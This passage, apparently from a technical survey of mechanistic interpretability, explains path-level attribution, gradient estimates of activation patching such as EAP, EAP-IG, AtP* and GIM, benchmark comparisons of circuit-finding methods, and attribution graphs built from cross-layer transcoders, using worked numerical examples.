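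Every familiar score then groups the paths in a particular way. Grouping them by where they start gives integrated gradients, and grouping them by the neuron they cross in one layer gives conductance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) groups them by channel, a set of neurons that share weights. A neuron's total splits exactly into totals for its outgoing edges, and each of those splits into totals for whole paths. In a transformer, some paths skip a layer's heads, so Liu and colleagues count the residual stream as one more route alongside them. The scores add up by construction, whatever the network computes, so their adding up is not evidence that any one of them matches the effect of an intervention.

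Path-level completeness would be of little use if researchers had to list every path. At a single point on the line, the strongest paths are easy to find, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and there are efficient methods for finding the longest routes through a graph without loops. This approach no longer works when researchers average over many points, because a path's product may be large and positive at one point and negative at another.

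Liu and colleagues therefore build paths link by link and keep an upper limit on the score each unfinished path could reach. To get this limit, they multiply the size of the product so far by the largest product any continuation could add, do this at every point on the line, and sum the results. The search always extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. Once a finished path scores higher than every remaining limit, no unseen path can be stronger. The search is not guaranteed to be fast in the worst case, but it found the strongest 100,000 of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer in 11 minutes on a laptop. For GPT-2 small, the derivatives between a single pair of layers would need 2.5 terabytes, so searching over single neurons is not yet practical in that model.

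In a three-layer network with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the paths accounted for half of the output. Accounting for half of the output required about 1 per cent of the edges or nearly 10 per cent of the neurons in a layer. Paths give the sparsest description by proportion, though 0.1 per cent of a billion is still a million paths.

### A quiet neuron with 16,384 paths

The main experiment uses a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Liu and colleagues looked for a neuron that is often active and usually matters, but whose contribution does not track its activation. They chose one in the first hidden layer that is active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for "3".

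The neuron's 128 × 128 = 16,384 onward paths cancel rather than all being weak. The positive paths and the negative paths each add up to a large total, about as large as when the neuron strongly raises or lowers another digit's logit. Much of this cancellation is still hidden one layer further on. Some neurons in the second hidden layer seem to carry little of the first neuron's influence only because the paths through them to the third layer cancel. The pattern was much the same with a black, grey, white or average image as the baseline.

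The choice of baseline did affect the signs. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign between the black baseline and another one. On these images, the neuron's activation lay between its activations on the two baselines, so it rose along the line from one baseline to the image and fell along the line from the other. A contribution is always relative to a stated alternative, just as a patching effect is.

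The researchers had chosen this neuron because it was unusual, so they repeated the analysis for the whole layer, with every combination of digit and logit. The ratio of gross contribution, which ignores signs, to net contribution was roughly three times as large for whole paths as for the neuron's outgoing edges, and the results agreed closely across networks trained from three random seeds. Some increase was inevitable because splitting a sum more finely can never reduce its gross total, so the finding is the size of the increase.

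Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in two other systems. In a model fitted to recordings from the mouse retina, with 256 paths between cell types for each output cell, the gross contribution was a median of 6.2 times the net across 36 cells. In an image transformer, paths through an attention head in both of two chosen layers had a small net contribution, made up of positive and negative parts of similar size.

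### When a contribution of zero hides a dependence

Cancellation between paths does not by itself make a net score misleading. In the linear example with weights of 6 and −6, a net of 0 was correct. A small function that Liu and colleagues use as a toy model shows how the net can go wrong:

d = a + b − ab

The inputs a and b each feed d directly and also feed a mediator c = ab, which enters d with a weight of −1. If the inputs are a = −1 and b = 2 and the baseline is zero, then a = −α and b = 2α along the line from the baseline to the inputs, as α goes from 0 to 1. On the direct path from a, the derivative is always 1 and a changes at a rate of −1, so the contribution is −1. On the path from a through c, the derivative of c with respect to a is b, or 2α. Multiplying this by the weight of −1 and by a's rate of change gives 2α, which integrates to a contribution of 1.

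| Path | Contribution | Effect with all other paths intact | Effect with all other paths at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a through c to d | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b through c to d | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Each effect in the last two columns is the output with the path minus the output without it. The function's value is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and only the contributions sum to that. Removing one path at a time counts the product ab twice, and adding one path at a time to the baseline leaves it out.

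The two paths from a contribute −1 and 1, which sum to 0. Yet d would be 2 instead of 3 if a were 0, so the output depends on an input whose complete score is zero. This happens because the effect of a depends on b. Changing a from 0 to −1 raises d by 1 when b is 2 and lowers it by 1 when b is 0. The score of 0 is the average of these two effects. This average is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that gives each part the average effect of adding it to the parts already included, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts.

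The opposite error, a high score for an input whose removal changes nothing, matters more for anyone who takes a high score as a sign of difference-making. With inputs of 0 and 1, the same function is logical OR. If a and b are both 1, d is 1 and each input gets a contribution of ½, but setting only one of them to 0 leaves d at 1. No complete score could avoid this error here, because the scores have to sum to 1, while the effects of removing each input separately sum to 0.

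Completeness therefore does not imply counterfactual dependence in the actual context. When Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) test attributions against known causal effects in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, they account for this difference by comparing only how the two methods rank the inputs, since the effects need not satisfy completeness.

### The case for an average

Liu and colleagues defend the difference between their measure and path patching. A patching effect depends on which other paths are intact, and they see no reason to favour one such context when summarising a path's role. Measuring every context would take 2ᵏ⁻¹ comparisons for each of k paths, while computing the contribution takes only one backward pass for each step along the line. Contributions also always sum to the same total, so researchers can use them, but not the 5 and 1 at the foot of the table, to compare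 the amount of cancellation between paths, edges and neurons on one scale.

They also argue that patching makes one large change, which can push the network outside its normal operating range, whereas integration adds up many small ones. This only partly avoids the problem, because the inputs along the line can also be unnatural. Lu and colleagues note that their number-neutral baseline typically doesn't correspond to any English word.

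The contribution also isn't always the Shapley value. The two agree when the output is linear in each path's copy of the input while the other copies stay fixed, as in the toy function. They can differ in networks with ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Setting either input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends on both, even though integrated gradients scores the second as 0.

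Liu and colleagues used their MNIST neuron to test how far the average departs from actual interventions in a trained network. They took the neuron's 100 strongest paths on images of a 3 and patched each one in 3,001 contexts. In one context, they left the rest of the first hidden layer intact. In the others, they set each of the other 127 neurons in the layer to its baseline value with a probability of 10, 25 or 50 per cent. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the gap between them was much smaller than many of the variations between contexts.

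For all 100 combinations of digit and logit, they also patched all the neuron's positive paths together, then all the negative ones, then all 16,384. The effects nearly matched the corresponding sums of contributions. Patching all 16,384 paths amounts to patching the neuron itself, so its small net contribution on images of a 3 correctly indicated that, on average, the logit for "3" would hardly have changed without it. The path scores help explain this by showing that the neuron's strong opposing influences balance.

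This is good evidence that the average can be close to the actual effect, but it comes from one neuron in a small network. The results are also averaged over images, so the two might differ more on any single image. The contexts varied only the other neurons in the same layer, and the network had no attention heads, which multiply one signal by another much as the toy function does.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scores for input features that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores. Linear means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The paper proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when using such a score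 to infer how the output responds to limited changes in a feature around its actual value.

Two functions of one variable show why. Both go from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, but one rises steadily while the other rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls. An attribution method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 2 for both, although a small increase at x = 2 would raise the first output and lower the second. The theorem covers the worst case over all models in a class, and it concerns changes near the actual input, not replacing the input with the baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly which change is of interest and then running the model repeatedly with that change.

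## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Measuring a patching effect exactly takes at least one run of the network. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so patching each edge on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Using smaller nodes increases the number of runs. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

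### From a patch to a gradient

If the output is close to linear in a component with clean activation a and corrupted activation a′, then

Y(a′) − Y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

with the derivative taken in the clean run. This estimate is called attribution patching. It works like the shortcut of activation times gradient from the last section, except that the component moves to its corrupted value instead of to zero. One run on the corrupted input gives every a′, one run on the clean input gives every a, and one backward pass gives every derivative. Three passes therefore score every component on that pair of prompts.

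Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. Because a receiver's input is a sum, patching one sender's contribution changes that input by the change in the sender's output. The estimated effect is

edge score = (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂(receiver's input)

where z and z′ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs. The same gradient serves every edge into a receiver, so scoring edges still takes only three passes.

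The gradient at the receiver's input sums over every path from the receiver to the output, so an EAP score combines the effects of all paths through an edge, as exact edge patching does.

Chaining these scores by multiplying them along a path gives a number with no useful meaning, because each score is already an effect on the final output. For example, suppose m = 2x and y = 3m, and x changes from 1 to 0. The edge from x to m gets a score of −1 × 6 = −6, and the edge from m to y gets −2 × 3 = −6, so the product is 36.

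High scores on every edge of a path don't show that an effect travels along the whole path, either. Suppose component B outputs two numbers. The first depends on A and goes straight to the output. The second depends on other parts of the network, and component C reads only that one. The edges from A to B and from B to C can both have large, accurate scores even though A has no effect on C through B. An accurate edge score measures how much the output would change for a given pair of prompts if we patched that one edge and left the rest of the network intact.

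### Flat gradients

Like activation times gradient, this estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values. For example, when x goes from −1 to 2 in y = ReLU(x), y rises from 0 to 2, but the derivative at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. They run the network on several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, average the gradients, and multiply the average by the change in the sender's output. From −1 to 2, the slope of the ReLU is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔ and the estimate is 3 × ⅔ = 2, which is correct. With the five blends that Hanna and colleagues use in practice, the estimate would be 1.8.

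The correction is less exact inside a real network. EAP-IG blends the token vectors at the input, and activations in later layers need not change at a steady rate as the blend changes. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change can then give a wrong estimate. Another version interpolates between activations instead, but it needs more compute as the number of layers grows.

Flat gradients also rule out some output measures for plain EAP. The popular KL divergence, for example, measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. In the unpatched clean run it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would get a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this by using blended inputs.

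Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, patched all the other edges with corrupted values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, circuits built from EAP scores recovered none of the performance until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP had missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly. On the names task, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly recovered over 80 per cent of the logit difference as edges were added, while circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent.

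EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, but its scores are closer to the true effects only in some respects. Its scores correlated with exact patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and across all edges EAP's ranking agreed better with the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was better mostly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

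### Saturated attention

Attention often produces near-zero gradients. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, whose query-key products are 10 and 0. The first position gets an attention weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the first product is only about 0.00005. If patching a key changes the first product from 10 to −10, the gradient estimate is a fall of about 0.0009 in the weight. The weight actually falls by almost 1, because the head now attends to the other position.

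Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the attention step exactly. They combine corrupted queries with clean keys, or clean queries with corrupted keys, and recalculate the attention weights. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In the language model Pythia-12B, this correction removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in.

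### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

A small error in estimating one effect can also cause a large relative error in the total when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect, through one later layer, is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

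GradDrop fixes this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, the direct effect. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer network, this would raise the example's score from 0.1 to 1. GradDrop and the attention fix together make up AtP\*.

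A GradDrop score is no longer an estimate of the total effect. If the two effects were exactly 10 and −10, patching the component would change nothing, but its score would still be about 0.9. Kramár and colleagues can accept this because they use the scores only to make a shortlist. They then patch the highest-scoring components one by one and discard any that have little effect. Overestimates only add a few extra runs, whereas they would never find a component that the estimate had ranked too low.

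They give some evidence that cancellation causes such misses. Of the three Pythia-12B neurons with the worst underestimates that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its underestimate. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, since a component's effects seldom cancel on every prompt.

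To check whether the shortlist left out any important components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside it. If subsets that include a component have about the same effect as subsets without it, its effect is probably small, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on that effect. The test assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which would not hold for redundant components.

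### Scores pooled over token positions

The same edge exists at every token position, and many circuit searches add up its scores over positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) describes two resulting errors. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops to the bottom of the ranking. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions, even though the first edge's largest effect is bigger.

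A total of 0 may be the right estimate for patching the edge at all positions together, but the output still depends on the edge, because patching it at either position alone would have a large effect. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared rankings based on signed sums over positions with rankings based on absolute values. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when they changed only the sample of prompts.

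Their position-aware version of EAP gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also needs edges between positions, since attention heads move information from one position to another. To score an edge between positions, they patch a single query, key or value, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change in that output by the gradient there. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year, the resulting circuits performed as well as ordinary EAP circuits while using far fewer edges.

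When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span or when averaged over prompts.

### Changing the gradient itself

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2025, modifies the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies it by stopping the gradient at chosen points, which treats parts of the computation as constants. Edin, Christensen and colleagues take a similar approach in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the gradients that EAP uses.

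One of GIM's changes is to halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. Suppose x = 3 feeds both a query, 4x, and a key, 5x. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient is 120, so the ordinary estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect. Halving the gradient corrects this, but if x fed only the query, the ordinary estimate would be correct and the halved one too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for components that contribute more to one side of the product than the other.

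Another change treats the normalisation scale as a constant, so that the gradient leaves out the way normalisation boosts the remaining signals when one is removed. The last change concerns attention to several positions that carry the same information. The derivative of the output with respect to the attention score of position j is

∂Y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the s values are attention weights and each g is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. If a head splits its attention evenly between two positions with the same content, the g values are equal and the derivative is zero. GIM flattens the attention pattern during the backward pass, which brings in positions with different content and makes the derivative larger.

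However, the zero was correct for lowering only one of the two attention scores, because the head then reads the other position and the output stays the same. GIM aims to estimate what would happen if both scores changed together. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. An edge can therefore have a high GIM score even if removing it alone would change nothing. They say that whether to use the joint or the separate effect depends on which change the researcher has in mind.

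### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compares methods by the circuits they produce. It keeps a circuit's edges clean, patches all other edges with corrupted values, and computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference with the circuit C, with the full network N, or with every edge patched (∅). A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of different sizes and combines the results into two metrics:

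CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ contains a fraction k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the full network, including its mistakes, and 0 is best.

The table gives results for the names task and for multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Most come from Mueller and colleagues and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an open competition on the benchmark. The figures for IPE, the search over single paths, come from Brunello and colleagues. The ensemble, from Mondorf and colleagues, averages three versions of EAP with a method that learns which edges to remove.

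| Method | GPT-2 small, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
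| Ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| IPE, corrupted inputs | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so small differences on it mean little. Brunello and colleagues suggest that IPE does poorly on Qwen-2.5 because the model has more layers and the search finds too few of its edges.

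GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 over 11 model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Their CMD scores were similar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. That comparison uses the benchmark's original results, so it leaves out the competition entries.

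The results for exact edge patching are the most surprising in the table. EAP-IG only estimates what exact patching measures, yet its circuits for Qwen-2.5 were much closer to the full model than those from exact patching. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28 and the versions of EAP with corrupted inputs scored 0.71 to 0.81.

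They offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, while the benchmark patches many edges at once, and separate effects may not predict the joint one. The second reason makes the benchmark a limited test of single-edge estimates, because a method can do well by picking good sets of edges even if its scores are poor estimates of each edge's own effect.

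### How much the circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines how much these scores depend on the choice of prompts. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Some of this variation is real, since the output may depend more strongly on an edge for some prompts than for others, but the gradient estimate also adds noise.

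The researchers then used EAP-IG to test whether whole circuits were stable on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit using each one. They also tried fresh prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original ones. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one.

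| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts resampled | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their edges. Resampling may have had the largest effect because it repeats some prompts and omits others, which leaves fewer distinct prompts to average over.

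Choices within the method mattered too. On the date-range completion task, the researchers ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama model. One version gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28 in the most typical circuit, for an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low figure, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 edges had matched.

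The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so the circuits may share a stable core of important edges while the weaker ones vary. But a researcher who finds an edge in one of these circuits can't assume it would appear in another. Patching that edge directly on the prompts of interest takes only a few runs and removes the noise that the gradient estimate adds.

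## Attribution graphs: linear contributions between features

The methods in the last section mostly score edges between attention heads and MLPs. Each of these components does many jobs, so a diagram of them doesn't show what information passes along an edge. Attribution graphs use features as nodes instead. An edge in an attribution graph measures how much one feature adds to the input of another, whereas an EAP score estimates an edge's effect on the final output. Within a simplified copy of the network, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, but they don't always show what the feature would do if one of them were missing.

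### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

MLPs make it hard to link features directly. A signal from an early feature to a later one passes through thousands of non-linear neurons, and its strength depends on what else those neurons receive. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got round this by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder. Every transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream. The decoder vector d is what the feature adds to the layer's output, in proportion to its activation a. If feature s comes before feature t at the same token position, then

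contribution of s to t = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames triggers a later feature. The dot products also show which other features could trigger it on other prompts. To trace a behaviour, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature, find its largest contributors, and repeat the search for each one.

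Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, extended this method in March 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer n,

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

where xₙ is the residual stream, aₙ holds the activations of the layer's features, and ŷₙ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. The matrix Eₙ contains the encoder vectors, and Dₖₙ contains the decoder vectors through which features in layer k write to layer n. JumpReLU passes on its input unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₙ and the true output at every layer, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

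Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph because each feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the longer graph, the "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If the original network does this too, the shorter graph is missing part of the mechanism.

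### A full replacement and a local one

The full replacement model uses a reconstruction in place of every MLP and runs attention as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent.

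Small errors build up across the layers of this model. The transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs with an average normalised error of about 11.5 per cent, and errors in earlier layers altered the residual stream that later features took as input. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an image model, whose performance stayed close to the original when the researchers replaced only late layers but fell when they replaced all layers at all positions.

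A graph of the full replacement would therefore often explain an answer that the original model didn't give. Ameisen and colleagues instead build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold these fixed. They also add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 10 in some direction and the transcoder gives 8, an error term of 2 brings the total back to 10.

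Every layer then receives the same input as in the original run, so the final logits are identical. They would be identical with any transcoder, even one with no active features, because the error terms would supply whatever the features didn't. The match is therefore no evidence that the features perform the same computation as the neurons they replace.

The match also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. They stay fixed even when a researcher changes something in the model. Suppose removing an earlier feature would lower the MLP's true output from 10 to 3 and the reconstruction from 8 to 2. The error term would stay at 10 − 8 = 2, so the local model would output 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 3.

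### What one edge contains

The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is a "virtual weight", the amount by which the target's input changes for each unit of the source's activation. For a cross-layer feature,

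w = Σₙ dₛₙᵀ Jₙ eₜ

where dₛₙ is the vector that the source writes to layer n, eₜ is the target's encoder vector, and the sum runs over the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's. The matrix Jₙ carries a vector from layer n to the target with attention and normalisation fixed. It is itself a sum over routes. At each attention layer, a route either continues along the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through one head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and a fixed matrix.

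With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 small, four attention layers already give 13⁴ = 28,561 of these routes between two features at the same token position, and more go through other positions. A route that goes through another feature is a path of two or more edges in the graph, not part of a single edge.

One edge can therefore combine large effects of opposite sign. Suppose the source's activation is 2 and three routes lead to the target. The residual stream has a weight of 0.75. One head has an attention weight of 0.8 and multiplies the signal by 0.5, giving 0.4. Another has an attention weight of 0.7 and multiplies it by −1, giving −0.7. These sum to a virtual weight of 0.45, so the edge is 0.9, although the separate routes contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −1.4. The influence scores used to prune these graphs are computed from the absolute value of each edge's total, so they can't reveal cancellation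 inside an edge.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. Those feed a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit for "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph and then group similar features by hand.

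### Dividing up an input is not the same as removing part of it

A target's total input is the exact sum of its incoming edges, but the target activates only if that sum is above its threshold, so removing one contributor can switch it off. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 2 receives inputs of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 3. Removing the 1.5 input would switch the feature off, but removing either of the other two alone would not.

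| Contribution removed | Input left | Activation | Drop in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 together | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the 0.6 or the 0.9 lowers the activation by exactly that amount. Removing the 1.5 switches the feature off, which is a drop of 3, twice the strength of the edge. Removing the two weaker contributions together also switches it off, although their edges add up to only 1.5. The edges correctly divide up the input of 3, but they don't include the threshold, which a researcher needs to work out what each removal would do.

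An edge can also be larger than the effect of removing it. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time as Dunefsky and colleagues. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, they studied a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, using text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]". At the "3", a feature for opening brackets contributed 314.2 per cent of the bracket feature's activation, while features for closing brackets reduced it. Removing the opening-bracket contribution could lower the activation by at most 100 per cent, since a feature's activation can't go below 0.

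Ge and colleagues note that thresholds make longer paths harder to predict than single edges. A feature's direct effect on the next feature's input is linear, but its indirect effects may not be, because a feature along the way may switch off. In the table's example, the source that contributes 0.6 might also help activate the one that contributes 1.5. Removing the first source could then switch off the second and, with it, the target, but the 0.6 edge doesn't include this indirect effect.

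Linear graphs let researchers evaluate a circuit without intervening on the network. Ge and colleagues prove that a target's activation equals the sum of the scores of all the starting nodes in the circuit. They see avoiding intervention as an advantage because removing part of a network can trigger backup behaviour, in which other parts take over. This is useful for describing how the network produced its output on a particular run. But if backups would have taken over, the output would not have changed much without the circuit, and the sum can't show that.

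### Why attention went where it did

The graph also leaves out some influences because the local replacement model holds attention patterns fixed. The graph's edges trace the information that attention heads move, but not why the heads attend to a particular position. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

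For some prompts, this omission makes the graph nearly useless. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model probably attends to "Sally" because that word followed the earlier "Aunt", as the account of induction heads suggests, but the graph doesn't contain this step.

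The second example is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chooses option B, 1945, and the graph traces this answer back to the letter "B" in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model recognised that B was right. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features on the right option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. So a feature can be essential to the answer even though the graph has no strong path from it to the output.

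### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this gap by breaking down the attention score, the query-key product behind each attention weight. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

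Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Ge and colleagues had already used this breakdown on a text that repeats "WebM". At the second "Web", a "Web" feature combined with a "previous token was Web" feature on the earlier "M", so an induction head in GPT-2 small attended to that "M".

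Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. This is impractical in the original graphs because one edge can include so many chains of heads. They therefore use sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The part of an edge that goes through head h is then

aₛ aₜ × (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attention weight

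where a and v are again activations and feature vectors, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices that the head applies to the information it moves. A researcher can use this formula to find the heads that carry an edge and then use the pairwise breakdown to see why they attended there.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had already copied the information from "Aunt" to "Sally", guided by a feature for first names at "Sally" and a feature for titles at "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input that determined where the first group attended, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

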